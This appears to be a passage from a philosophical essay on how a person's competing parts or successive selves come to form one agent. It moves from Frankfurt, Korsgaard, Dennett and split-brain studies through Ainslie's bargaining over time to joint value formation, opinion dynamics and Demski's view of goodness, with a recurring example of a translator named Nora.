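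Frankfurt replied in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* that the series can stop at a point that isn't arbitrary. Someone who has checked a sum and is confident of the answer has no reason to check it again, even though she could. Likewise, a person can settle on a desire wholeheartedly, with no remaining conflict that would give her a reason to keep questioning it. Frankfurt later wrote that identifying with a desire requires being satisfied with it, which means having no interest in changing it.

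This ends the regress, but it makes unity partly a matter of not being troubled. A depressed or exhausted person may have no interest in changing, but we wouldn't say that he had made his desires his own. Agnes Callard discusses people who are trying to care about something they don't care about yet. Frankfurt's view is also hard to apply to them, because they are far from satisfied with the desires they have.

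### Dennett's centre of gravity

Korsgaard and Frankfurt both look for something a person does that unifies her. Daniel Dennett thought that much of the puzzle comes from looking for the self among the parts. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), he compares the self to a chair's centre of gravity. No atom in the chair is its centre of gravity, but the idea helps us predict when the chair will tip over. In Dennett's account, people produce a stream of stories about what they do and why, and the self is the character those stories are about. Assuming that there is such a character helps us predict what a complicated body will do next.

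Dennett imagines a robot that writes novels about a character called Gilbert, whose adventures closely match the robot's own. If someone locks the robot in a cupboard, the novel describes Gilbert being locked in one. No part of the robot is Gilbert, and no part needs to understand the story.

Dennett's treatment of the self as an abstraction avoids the regress of inner agents, because an abstraction doesn't need parts of its own to explain how it works. But an abstraction also can't cause anything. If Nora stays at her desk because she thinks of herself as someone who never misses a deadline, what affects her behavior is her telling of that story, which is something her brain does. David Velleman argued in *The Self as Narrator* (2005) that Dennett should therefore have gone further. People try to make their stories true, and a system that says what it will do and then does it because it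 said so seems to be a real agent, not just a fictional one. In Velleman's version, stories help create the unity they describe. This fits everyday experience well, but it assumes a storyteller who can already hold the parts to a plan.

### The tyrannical soul

A single bad desire can also unify a person. Plato ranks five kinds of soul from best to worst. In the best, reason rules for the good of the whole. The others put honour, money, whatever desire comes along, or one overwhelming passion in charge.

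Korsgaard argues that the middle three of Plato's five kinds of soul stay unified only by luck. A man who lives for honour may be unable to surrender when surrender would be best for his city. One who lives for money holds down his other desires by force, and a strong enough temptation can break his control. To illustrate someone who follows each desire as it comes, she describes Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam. He is restless, so he goes for a walk. A book in a shop window attracts him, but before he can buy it a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking the beer, and his head hurts too much to study.

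A tyrannical soul, ruled by one obsession, can count as unified on several of these accounts. If Nora became obsessed with a rival translator and arranged her work, sleep and friendships around ruining him, she would be as unified as anyone could be on the combat model, since the same force would always win. Social choice theorists would call the obsession a dictator. In Frankfurt's terms, if she embraced the obsession, she would be like the willing addict, and fully whole. Dennett would find her self unusually easy to locate, because one motive would explain so much of what she does.

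Korsgaard needs to say that this Nora is defective as an agent, but she admits in a footnote that she can't show this in the same way as for the other three. She compares the tyrant to someone with a psychotic delusion, who can fit everything else around it but loses touch with reality, and she calls this only a sketch. A careful enough tyrant might stay in touch with reality, so unless someone completes the sketch, the constitution model doesn't show that only good values can unify a person. Plato's claim that a tyrannical soul is the least likely to do what it wants is true only if the parts it has enslaved still count as wanting something. How unity comes about matters as well as whether it does, because an obsession that has silenced Nora's other desires and a settlement among them may both produce steady behaviour, but only the settlement gives the other desires a say in what she values.

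### Split brains

The opposite test is a person whose unity has been physically damaged. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. The patients seem normal in everyday life, but in experiments researchers can show or hand something to only one half of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand.

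Thomas Nagel discussed these patients in *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness* (1971). In one experiment he describes, a patient held a pipe in his left hand, out of sight, and tried to write its name with that hand. He slowly wrote "PI", then sped up, changed the "I" to an "E" and finished writing "PENCIL". Apparently the left half of his brain had seen the first letters, guessed the word and taken over. The right half then regained control, crossed out the last five letters and drew a pipe.

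Nagel concluded that split-brain patients have no whole number of minds, after rejecting five other accounts. On the first two, the only mind is in the left half of the brain, and the right half is either an automaton or has conscious experiences that don't add up to a mind. On the other three, the patient has two minds, one mind with oddly disconnected contents, or one mind that splits in two only during experiments. He argued that the right half does too much to be an automaton, that the patients are too well integrated outside the laboratory to be two people, and that it is hard to believe an experimenter creates a second mind by showing someone a picture.

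Korsgaard is less troubled, because she thinks the unity of consciousness is just the ability to coordinate activities such as looking, remembering and moving. The two halves of the brain can do this without the corpus callosum, because if the left half turns the head to look at something, the right half feels the pull and looks too. According to Korsgaard, Nagel also came to think that unity is a matter of working together, but found this an unsatisfying way to think about ourselves.

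Later experiments make the division look less clean than it did in 1971. In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients could report that something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, and roughly where, equally well in speech and with either hand, which the older picture would not predict. But they couldn't compare an object on the left with one on the right. The researchers concluded that perception had split while the conscious agent had not. Lukas Volz, Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues replied in 2018 that there may still be two centres of control, because each half of the brain has some control over both arms and the halves can pass each other hints through the body. The experiments don't settle how many agents there are, because there were so few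 patients and their brains had had years to adapt.

Split-brain cases raise problems for each of the philosophical accounts. The patient with the pipe had one body, but that didn't force the two halves of his brain to agree on a word. It only made their disagreement a hindrance, so having one body gives the parts a reason to unite but doesn't unite them. Frankfurt's test is hard to apply in practice. Korsgaard mentions a patient who tried to hug his wife with one arm while fending her off with the other. We could ask him which movement he identifies with, but usually only the left half of the brain could answer.

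Dennett's account fits another case, which Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported in 1978. They showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to choose matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His story was coherent and described a single agent, but the half of his brain that told it didn't know why his left hand had chosen the shovel. So a fluent story is weak evidence that one agent was in control, and this includes the story Nora tells in the morning about why she stayed up.

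### Why be an agent?

In 2006, the philosopher David Enoch raised a different kind of objection, aimed at constitutivism. *Shmagency revisited* (Enoch 2011) describes constitutivism as a family of views that try to ground norms in what is constitutive of action and agency. Korsgaard's view is a leading example. Even if Korsgaard is right that nobody can act without trying to unify herself, Enoch imagines someone replying that she is happy to be a "shmagent" instead, a being as much like an agent as possible but without the aim of self-constitution. If agency is like a game, we seem to need a reason to play it, and its rules can't supply one.

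The usual reply is that nobody can avoid being an agent. Asking for a reason is already deliberating, so the shmagent acts as an agent when she asks her question. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because someone whom kidnappers force to play chess may be unable to leave the table and still have no reason to care about winning. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have mistaken where agency's norm gets its authority, and that the shmagency objection has much less force than they supposed.

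*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues more simply that agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, being a parent can give someone reasons to get up at night whether or not she had a reason to become one. This answers the demand for a prior reason well, but it doesn't show that agency supplies the reasons Korsgaard claims, and the tyrannical soul suggests that it may supply fewer.

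Enoch's question is about people, but a version of it applies to Nora's parts. Why should the resting part help to make up a single agent when it could hold out for sleep? If the parts are bargaining, the answer is that each gets more that way. Korsgaard can't use this answer. She objects that asking why a person's present self should cooperate with her future selves assumes the present self has reasons of its own before it has identified with anything. In her view, whatever Nora identifies with tonight, such as the book, usually already involves her future self. But at eleven at night people often favour the next hour over the next morning, knowing that they will regret it, and George Ainslie's account of the will begins with successive selves who want different things.

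## Self-control as a bargain between selves over time

George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist who also ran experiments on choice, theorized that the parts of a person that matter for self-control exist at different times. At lunchtime Nora wants to finish the chapter tonight. At eleven that night she wants to go to bed, and in the morning she wishes she had finished. Each of these selves is just Nora with the motives she has at that hour. It is hard to say whether her resting part could run her body alone, but the eleven o'clock Nora plainly can, because she has all of Nora's knowledge and skills. She almost certainly has preferences to bargain with.

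Bargaining between these selves is difficult because they never meet. The Nash solution assumes that the parties can hold each other to their agreement, but Nora at lunchtime cannot bind the Nora who will be at the desk that night. Ainslie thinks the selves can still reach a stable settlement, and that willpower consists of this settlement. The settlement needs no ruler, whereas in Korsgaard's constitution model reason has the authority to decide.

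### Why preferences reverse

Ainslie starts from the way people and animals value delayed rewards. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size *A* that arrives after a delay *D* has a present value of

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where a higher *k* means more impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and Nora can have a reward of 50 today or 90 tomorrow. The first is worth 50 to her and the second 90/2, or 45, so she takes the 50. If both rewards were ten days further off, they would be worth 50/11 and 90/12, or about 4.5 and 7.5, and she would rather wait for the 90.

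So her preference reverses as the rewards come closer. Six hours before the smaller reward is due, she values both at 40. If the smaller reward is available at eleven at night, Nora will sincerely intend to wait for the larger one until five in the afternoon, when she will change her mind.

Impatience alone doesn't produce this reversal. Under exponential discounting, the standard model in economics, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. Adding ten days to both delays shrinks the values of both rewards by the same factor, so their ranking can't change.

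A review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the writer John Cheever as its example. Someone like Cheever plans in the morning to be productive in the evening, but has to get through an afternoon in which he prefers drinking. He could try to remove the temptation in advance. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, even pigeons were more likely to choose a larger, later reward if they could make that choice early and so block the smaller one. But people often undo such measures, like smokers who destroy their cigarettes and then go out to buy more.

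### Treating tonight as a precedent

Suppose Nora will face the same choice ten times, ten days apart, beginning tonight. If she expects to do every time whatever she does tonight, she is really choosing between two series:

Always taking the smaller reward: 50/1 + 50/11 + 50/21 + … + 50/91 ≈ 63.4

Always waiting: 90/2 + 90/12 + 90/22 + … + 90/92 ≈ 68.1

Waiting is worth 5 less tonight but is worth more in every later comparison, because the later rewards are all some way off. Ainslie calls evaluating the whole series of choices together bundling. With these numbers, waiting becomes the better option if the series has at least four choices. Bundling would not change an exponential discounter's choice, because they would rank every later pair the same way as the first.

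But Nora can't choose for her later selves, so tonight's choice matters to the series only if it changes what they do. Seen from tonight, waiting on all nine later occasions is worth about 9.6 more than giving in on all of them, while waiting tonight is worth 5 less than giving in. Waiting tonight is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of waiting on each later occasion by more than about 52 percentage points. If Nora is certain that she will wait on the later occasions whatever she does tonight, or certain that she will give in, she may as well take the 50.

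### Rules, lapses and exceptions

In Ainslie's theory, a personal rule is a policy that Nora keeps because she sees each choice as a test of whether she will go on keeping it. Ainslie compares her successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if they all cooperate. Each self would most like to take the smaller reward while every later self waits for the larger one. Tonight's Nora is deterred because a lapse would lower her own expectation of the larger rewards to come. In an ordinary repeated game, the other players can punish a defector, but tonight's Nora will be gone before any later Nora could punish her.

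She can avoid this loss by persuading herself that tonight doesn't count, perhaps because it is her birthday or the deadline is unusual. If her later selves accept the exception, she gets the 50 and keeps the rule. If they see it as an excuse, they will expect more excuses. This is why "no work after midnight" is easier to keep than "don't stay up too late", which offers a new loophole every night. People also find loopholes in rules that look strict. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, discuss the economist Thomas Schelling's thoughts about such strategies and imagine a smoker who promises to pay a fine whenever her friends catch her smoking, then arranges trips out of town by herself.

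Repeated lapses can also lead someone to give up on part of a rule and say, for example, that she has to smoke after a meal. She then feels that she can't control a choice she has stopped fighting. Someone very afraid of lapsing may instead keep so far from temptation that any relaxation feels like a defeat.

The outcome of this bargain depends on expectations, which can be self-fulfilling. If Nora has kept her rule for a year, she has a strong reason to keep it tonight because she has a lot of confidence to lose, whereas if she broke it last week, she may have almost no confidence left to lose. Ainslie (2012), in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, accepts that one cannot work out a unique set of preferences from a person's earlier incentives. History can therefore decide the outcome, as it can for the learners in Humphrys's robot, and two people with the same discount curve and the same rewards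 could settle into opposite habits.

### Do people and animals bundle?

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats a choice between two levers. One delivered sugar solution immediately, and the other delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. Over 72 sessions, the immediate amount varied between 25 and 150 microlitres. In half the sessions, a single press delivered the chosen reward three times in a row, with the same delay each time. When the immediate reward was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, which made the choice close, the rats waited more often if the rewards came in threes. The difference was large in the first half of the experiment and smaller, though still statistically significant, in the second.

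This supports the arithmetic of bundling, but one press fixed all three rewards, so the rats had no chance to lapse. A personal rule has to work even though the person can still choose differently each time.

In *Making Choices in Anticipation of Similar Future Choices Can Increase Self-control* (2001), Kirby and Guastello offered students a series of weekly choices between a smaller reward and a larger, later one, with money in one experiment and pizza in another. Students waited more often when they had to choose for all the weeks at once. In another condition, the experimenters only suggested that the present choice might indicate what the student would choose later. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) reports that this suggestion had a significant effect with pizza but not with money.

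Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues repeated the comparison in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers in Cape Town. Participants made four choices two weeks apart and received the money they chose. Smokers waited more often when the experimenters either suggested that they think of the choices as a series or made the first choice binding for the rest. Non-smokers didn't wait more often in either case. The researchers had expected non-smokers to benefit less, on the theory that they already think of their choices as a series. But the groups were very small, because the study divided the 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers among three conditions.

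Ainslie himself came to think that neither experiment had shown bundling in people because, as he and his colleagues wrote, both had serious methodological flaws. Their own experiment offered 230 students in Atlanta real payments of $10 to $300 on one date, or more money 28 days later. Some students made single choices, and others faced series of two or three, which they could decide separately or had to decide in the same way. They estimated that about 70 per cent of single choices fitted hyperbolic discounting and 30 per cent fitted exponential discounting, and that the exponential share was higher when choices came in series, as one would expect if bundling makes people more consistent. The estimates are very imprecise, though, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 57 per cent for the exponential share of single choices.

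Another weakness of earlier experiments with people was that a bundle of three rewards was also a larger reward, and people tend to be more patient about larger sums. Stein and Madden avoided this by splitting the same total into instalments. They asked 252 adults to choose between an imaginary $500 now and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay until the two were about equally attractive. On average, people would wait 266 days for a single payment, 443 days for the first of three instalments, and 715 days for the first of nine. The hyperbolic formula, applied to each person's answers about single payments, predicted average delays for the instalments that were about a tenth shorter than the actual ones, although individuals varied a great deal.

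The evidence that bundled rewards make people more patient is fairly good. Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, counted four bundling experiments with people, three of them successful. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, found a stronger effect on losses than on gains among 302 smokers. There is much less evidence that people bundle choices without outside help. Some researchers have proposed the opposite effect, in which a person who looks ahead to many breakfasts picks an unhealthy one today because they can choose healthy ones later.

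### How well the curve fits

The hyperbola may be the wrong curve for many people, or for many kinds of reward. It is hard to test with money, because someone who takes $50 now can spend it later, and someone waiting for $90 can borrow. In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found little sign of reversals when people allocated money between dates, but much more when the same people allocated tedious work, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters. The result for work is more relevant to Nora's case, which concerns work and sleep.

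Bundling doesn't depend on the exact discount curve, either. Many economists use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which reduces the value of every delayed reward by a fixed proportion and then discounts exponentially. Suppose Nora values any delayed reward at half its size, with no further discounting. She still prefers 50 today to 90 tomorrow, and still prefers 90 in eleven days to 50 in ten. If she decides ten such choices together, with only the first offering an immediate reward, always taking the smaller reward is worth 275 to her and always waiting is worth 450. Ainslie rejects this model and argues for the pure hyperbola, but his account of rules seems to require only that the extra appeal of immediate rewards fades with delay. When people's discounting is purely exponential, their successive selves agree and have nothing to bargain about.

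### Bratman's objection

Michael Bratman's *Planning and Temptation* (1996) raises a different problem. It imagines a pianist who performs every night and plays badly if he drinks. Each evening a friend offers him good wine at dinner. Drinking tonight may be a sign that he will drink tomorrow, but that doesn't mean abstaining tonight would change what he does tomorrow, just as pushing up a barometer's needle doesn't prevent rain. Unless abstaining tonight makes him more likely to abstain tomorrow, he gives up the wine and gains only encouraging evidence about his future behavior.

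Ainslie replies that the prediction is itself a cause. Tomorrow the pianist will remember what he did tonight and use it to judge whether he can still trust his resolution. Ainslie and colleagues make the same point about someone deciding whether to jog in the rain, who believes that running today will influence her later decisions but not guarantee them.

I think this meets the objection in principle, but the theory then works only if the effect is large enough. In Nora's example, one night's choice had to shift the chance of each later good choice by 52 percentage points, which seems a lot for a single evening. The required shift would be smaller if the series were longer, or if she saw keeping this rule as a test of whether she could keep any resolution at all.

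Bratman's own account relies on plans. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate what they do on different days, so they settle some questions in advance and don't reopen them without a good reason. He adds a condition about regret to explain why someone should stick to a plan when her preferences have temporarily shifted. Roughly, Nora should keep to her plan if she would later be glad she had and would regret abandoning it.

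This condition distinguishes temptation from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you will have the money by morning whether or not you then drink it. Nobody would be glad to have drunk it, so Bratman thinks drinking it would be irrational.

His account also covers a temptation that will never recur, where there is no series to bundle. Its weak point is the case of Nora, tired at her desk, because tomorrow's regret is delayed and she has already discounted it. Bratman can say that a planning agent cares about how she will look back on what she does, but then this concern is what holds her selves together, and Ainslie would ask what keeps it strong enough at eleven o'clock.

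### What should we do?

Team reasoning removes the need for each self to influence the others. The economist Michael Bacharach developed the idea in *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), using a game in which two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. A player who asks "What should I do?" can conclude only that she should match the other player's choice, even though High looks obviously right. A player who asks "What should we do?" sees that both choosing High is best, so she chooses High.

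The philosopher Natalie Gold applies this to willpower by treating a person as a team over time. Tonight's Nora asks which pattern of ten choices would be best for Nora over the whole period. If every night counts equally, always waiting yields 900 and always giving in yields 500, so her part tonight is to wait.

The two theories differ most clearly on the tenth night. No later choices depend on that one, so a self who is only bargaining takes the 50. If the ninth self foresees this, she knows that her waiting won't lead the tenth self to wait, so she takes the 50 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier night. A defender of Ainslie can answer that people seldom know which occasion will be the last. A team reasoner doesn't need this answer, because waiting is her part of the best pattern even on the tenth night.

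Team reasoning also changes who the agent is. In a bargain, each self asks what would be best by her own standards, given how the others will respond, and she keeps to the rule only while it benefits her. In team reasoning, the options are patterns of choices over many evenings, which no single self could carry out alone. The agent comparing them is Nora over time, and tonight's self acts as a member of that agent.

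But the team needs a ranking of the patterns, and counting every night equally was an assumption. If each self cares only about rewards still to come, and discounts them as before, the first seven of the ten would prefer everyone to wait, but the last three would prefer everyone to give in. The team therefore can't get its ranking from unanimous agreement. A majority vote would favour waiting by seven to three, but that would mean aggregating the preferences of selves who are never present together.

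The theory also doesn't give tonight's Nora a reason to think as "we". Bacharach thought this depends on how a person frames the situation, which people don't simply choose. Nora may naturally think of the whole book and the whole month when she is rested, but only of the next hour when she is tired.

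## Values formed together in an ongoing process

Joint value formation changes what the parts want, as a year of bad late nights might do to Nora's working and resting parts. When her parts only bargain or reason as a team, each still wants what it wanted before.

### What joint formation requires

Let *vᵢ*(*t*) stand for what part *i* values at time *t*, and *V*(*t*) for what Nora as a whole values. An aggregation rule works out the whole's values from the parts' values and stops there:

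*V* = *f*(*v*₁, *v*₂, …)

In joint value formation, what each part values next depends on the other parts, on the whole, and on whatever happens in the meantime, *e*(*t*):

*vᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *gᵢ*(*v*₁(*t*), *v*₂(*t*), …, *V*(*t*), *e*(*t*))

Four features set this apart from voting, adding or bargaining in their textbook forms.

- The parts' values change because the parts interact.
- The whole acts back on the parts. Once Nora thinks of herself as someone who doesn't work after midnight, she turns down rushed jobs, and her working part gradually loses its taste for them.
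- New options and concepts appear. Suppose a colleague proposes that they translate a book together in the mornings. Neither of Nora's parts had any view about this, because neither had thought of it.
- The order of events matters. If Nora wins a prize for a solo translation before the colleague asks, she may think of translating as something one does alone, and refuse. If the colleague asks first, she may come to care about shared work, and the prize may then mean less to her.

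Dependence on history doesn't by itself mean that values are formed together, since Humphrys's robot and Critch's contract both depend on history although the parts' aims never change. Under Critch's contract, the order of events may not matter. If neither Alice nor Bob changes their forecast from day to day, two wet days and a dry one produce the same weights in any order, because the weights are updated by multiplication and the order of the factors doesn't affect the result.

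A useful test of whether Nora's final values are an aggregate of her parts' values is whether a rule written down beforehand could derive them from the parts' starting values alone. If the rule could also use everything that has happened since, any process that doesn't involve chance would count as aggregation. *Ah Motiva 2*, an essay on how minds acquire new values, gives the example of valuing parliamentary government. Someone with this value wants a parliament to settle questions that nobody has thought of yet, which is different from having a ranking of budgets or wars. One could infer a ranking from the parliament's decisions afterwards, but working it out in advance might require simulating the debates.

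### Parts that average their views

Parts can keep changing one another's minds without forming values together, as in a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974.

Suppose two of Nora's parts disagree about what share of her evenings she should spend working. The resting part starts at 0 and the working part at 1. Every week, each part replaces its view with a weighted average of both views. The resting part gives its own view a weight of 0.8 and the working part's view 0.2. The working part is more easily swayed, and gives its own view 0.6 and the resting part's view 0.4.

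| Week | Resting part | Working part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.376 | 0.064 |

Both views approach 1/3. Each part has changed a great deal, and only because of the other. But we could have calculated the result on the first day by giving the resting part's starting view a weight of 2/3 and the working part's a weight of 1/3. This weighted sum stays the same every week, so the two views must converge on it. In week 1, for example, it is 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1/3. The same weights work for any starting views, so the process amounts to linear pooling spread over several weeks.

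The resting part has twice as much influence as the working part because the working part gives it twice as much weight as it gives the working part. In larger groups, each member's influence on the final consensus depends on its "eigenvector centrality" in the table of weights, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Roughly, a member has a lot of influence if influential members give its views a lot of weight.

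Even when the weights change over time or the parts take turns updating, the result is still a weighted average of the starting views, with weights set by a timetable that has nothing to do with what the parts think. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, describe two agents, one of whom never listens while the other listens less and less. If the listener gives the stubborn agent a weight of 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, it still ends up agreeing completely. If the weights are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they shrink too quickly, and the listener moves only halfway to the stubborn agent's view. The order of updates can also change the result. If each part adopts the other's view when its turn comes, both end up with the starting view of the part that goes second.

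Hegselmann and Krause also study agents with "bounded confidence", who listen only to those whose views are close to their own. Suppose Nora's resting, careful and working parts start at 0, 0.4 and 1. Each week, each part takes a plain average of all the views within 0.5 of its own, including its own. The resting and careful parts both move to 0.2, while the working part has no other view in range and stays at 1 permanently. If the careful part had started at 0.5, it would have been in range of both the others. The three views would have become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 after one week, and all 0.5 after two. Moving the careful part's starting view by 0.1 therefore changes the working part's final view from 1 to 0.5. No fixed set of weights on the starting views gives the correct final views for every starting point.

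When influence depends on distance, the outcome is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the starting views, but those views still determine it exactly. A more serious limit of all these models is that no part can end up outside the range where the parts began, because an average always lies between the things averaged. Nora's parts could argue for years about what share of her evenings to spend on work without discovering that mornings would suit her better. New values can't come from averaging alone. They need something else, such as information, a new way of describing the options, or a new thing to want.

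### Learning from one another

Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, points out that people's stated views are themselves evidence. Suppose Alice ranks some restaurants and tells Bob her ranking. He might change his own because he wants her to enjoy the evening, because he infers from it which places are cheap, or because he trusts her taste. If people see one another's ballots before the count, they often have good reason to change their votes, and the new votes are evidence too. The preferences given to an aggregation rule therefore may not have settled.

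Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, who developed a model like DeGroot's, claimed that repeated averaging was the only rational way to combine conflicting judgements. Bradley gives a case where averaging fails, adapted here to Nora's parts. Her working part knows that the deadline is firm, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she is fit to work well. Her resting part knows that she is fit, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the deadline is firm. Each part therefore gives a probability of 0.3 to the deadline being firm and Nora being fit. Once they hear and trust each other's reports, both parts are certain that both claims are true, whereas any weighted average of their original probabilities would still be 0.3.

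Logarithmic pooling does reach the right answer here, because each part vetoes the possibilities it knows to be false. But it can't handle another of Bradley's cases, in which two scientists both report that a hypothesis is very probable. If they ran separate experiments, their agreement should make us more confident than if they ran one experiment together. Their opinions are the same either way, so a rule that uses only their opinions must get at least one of the two situations wrong.

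These examples are about beliefs, and a defender of aggregation could have the rule combine the parts' evidence as well as their opinions. List, Luskin and colleagues studied how discussion affects preferences in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using nine "deliberative polls". In these polls, the organisers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the original questions again. On thirteen issues, groups of 132 to 343 people ranked three to five options.

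The researchers measured how much structure the rankings had by finding the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line in Duncan Black's sense. As this share rises, majority voting becomes less likely to produce a cycle.

On average, the share rose by 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention, by 12 on the three that had received a moderate amount, and not at all on the three best known, which included the future of the British monarchy. The largest change, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on how the towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property tax revenue.

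In one Texas poll on electricity, the chance that two people with a clear favourite had the same one fell from 54 to 28 per cent, while the share whose preferences fit a single line rose from 37 to 50 per cent, so the participants weren't simply coming to agree. List and colleagues explain that people discussing energy may notice that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. They can then agree that this is the line that matters but disagree about where to stand on it.

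Some findings suggest that people were thinking rather than copying politicians they liked. On the issues where the researchers could measure knowledge, the share rose by an average of 15 points among the participants who knew most at the end and 5 points among the others. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the tax first and half discussed the local airport first. In both groups, most or all of the change on the tax came during the part of the weekend when they discussed it.

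The statistical support is weaker than these figures suggest. The best-fitting line can change between the two interviews, so List and colleagues could only roughly estimate the margin of error. The organisers also fixed the options in advance. Someone who learns that wind power is expensive may rank it lower just because she has always wanted low bills, so the polls are good evidence that discussion changes the rankings people bring to a vote, but weaker evidence that it changes what they care about most. The polls also suggest that voting and discussion are less opposed than they seem, because a majority vote is more likely to give a coherent answer after people have talked.

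### Coming to want something new

*Ah Motiva 2* describes how a mind can get a value nobody put into it by reinterpreting something it already has. For example, a person who has always used her voice for speaking might decide that God gave it to her so that she could sing. One aspect of her voice then has a purpose of its own. Similarly, Nora might come to see sleep as part of translating well, as a singer sees breathing as part of singing. Her working part would then no longer be giving something up when she goes to bed early. This would change what the dispute is about, which no division of her four hours could do.

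Agnes Callard argues that people can acquire values on purpose. In *Aspiration* (2018), she discusses a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. The student can't be acting on a love she doesn't have, and her other reasons, such as wanting a good grade, don't explain why she keeps trying to hear more in the music than she does. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which anticipates a value that she can so far only partly grasp. The person the student is trying to become sets the standard for judging her progress.

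The music student's case fits joint formation better than aggregation, because a rule that combined her present preferences would have no developed love of music to include. The main difficulty is that the later person approves of the change partly because the change produced her. A recruit who has spent a year in a cult may be just as grateful. Callard can reply that an aspirant does the work herself and knows that her understanding is incomplete, but a recruit can also work hard and feel that she has much to learn. Callard also starts with someone who is already one agent and can decide to take a class, so her account is better at explaining how a self changes than how parts first form one.

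In *On Social Facts* (1989) and later work, Margaret Gilbert argues that two people who go for a walk together have a joint commitment to do so "as a body". Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and if one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Gilbert extends this to beliefs and values. The members of a poetry group can be jointly committed to the view that a poem is moving, even if none of them is privately moved by it.

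Gilbert's poetry group shows that a whole can have a value that none of its members has, which neither Harsanyi's Pareto condition nor any averaging model allows. But the members' own wants don't change. Their commitment governs how they speak and act as a group, and they may still find the poem dull. The commitment also requires each party to make clear that it is ready to commit, and to know that the others have done the same. These requirements fit people walking together much better than Nora's urge to sleep, and they would be hard to apply to learners too simple to vote.

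The American philosopher George Herbert Mead argues that a self develops when someone learns to see herself as others see her, so there is no finished self to make the commitment. *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), compiled from his students' notes, describes how this happens. A small child at play pretends to be a parent or a shopkeeper, one role at a time. In a baseball game, she has to keep in mind what every other player expects of her. Eventually she can see herself from the point of view of the whole group, which Mead calls the "generalized other". He calls the attitudes she adopts from the group the "me", and her response to them the "I".

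If Mead is right, Nora's unity comes partly from other people, not only from her parts. A strict teacher may have shaped much of her working part's character, and her sense that she must answer in the morning for what she did at night may come from years of other people asking her about it. But Mead's account doesn't easily explain how a person comes to value something that her group doesn't. He attributes novelty to the "I", whose responses nobody can fully predict, including the person herself. This allows for new values but doesn't explain where they come from.

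### Goodness as a negotiation

Demski argues that personal values and moral goodness come about in the same way. He is replying to John Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. Wentworth describes a person's values as roughly whatever feels "yummy" to imagine, and goodness as whatever messages people spread about what others should value. He advises readers to keep the moral rules that help them get what they value in the long run and to drop the rest.

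Demski thinks this contrast is too sharp because one person's values are already a "negotiated aggregation". People also don't simply pursue whatever would reward them. Many avoid heroin even though they are confident they would enjoy it, because they don't want it to change what they want. In such cases, a person's values as a whole influence which individual desires develop, as they must if the whole and its parts form together.

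Demski then applies the same idea to groups. When someone says a thing is good, she is often expressing a preference, but in a form that invites people who dislike the thing to object. In a group that cooperates, "good" comes to mean what the group is jointly trying to bring about. If two groups come into conflict, they should try to bargain and form a larger group, partly by arguing about what is good. Demski suggests we can see this as discovering what is good rather than changing it. He also thinks goodness goes beyond human values, even combined ones, because it includes care for animals and leaves room for others who may join later, such as extraterrestrials or AI systems.

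The reader who argued that simple learners can't vote also worried that Demski conflates forming values together with aggregating preferences. The criticism is fair, because "aggregate preferences" and "bargain" suggest that the parties arrive with fixed wants, while the heroin example is about controlling how wants develop. Demski himself notes that once a group cooperates well, everyone's behaviour serves the common aims, so individual preferences are hard to tell from collective ones. That could be because the members' values have changed, or because they are keeping a deal. The reader thinks a self can only plausibly arise from simpler parts if they form its values together, and would like to describe what people do together in the same way.

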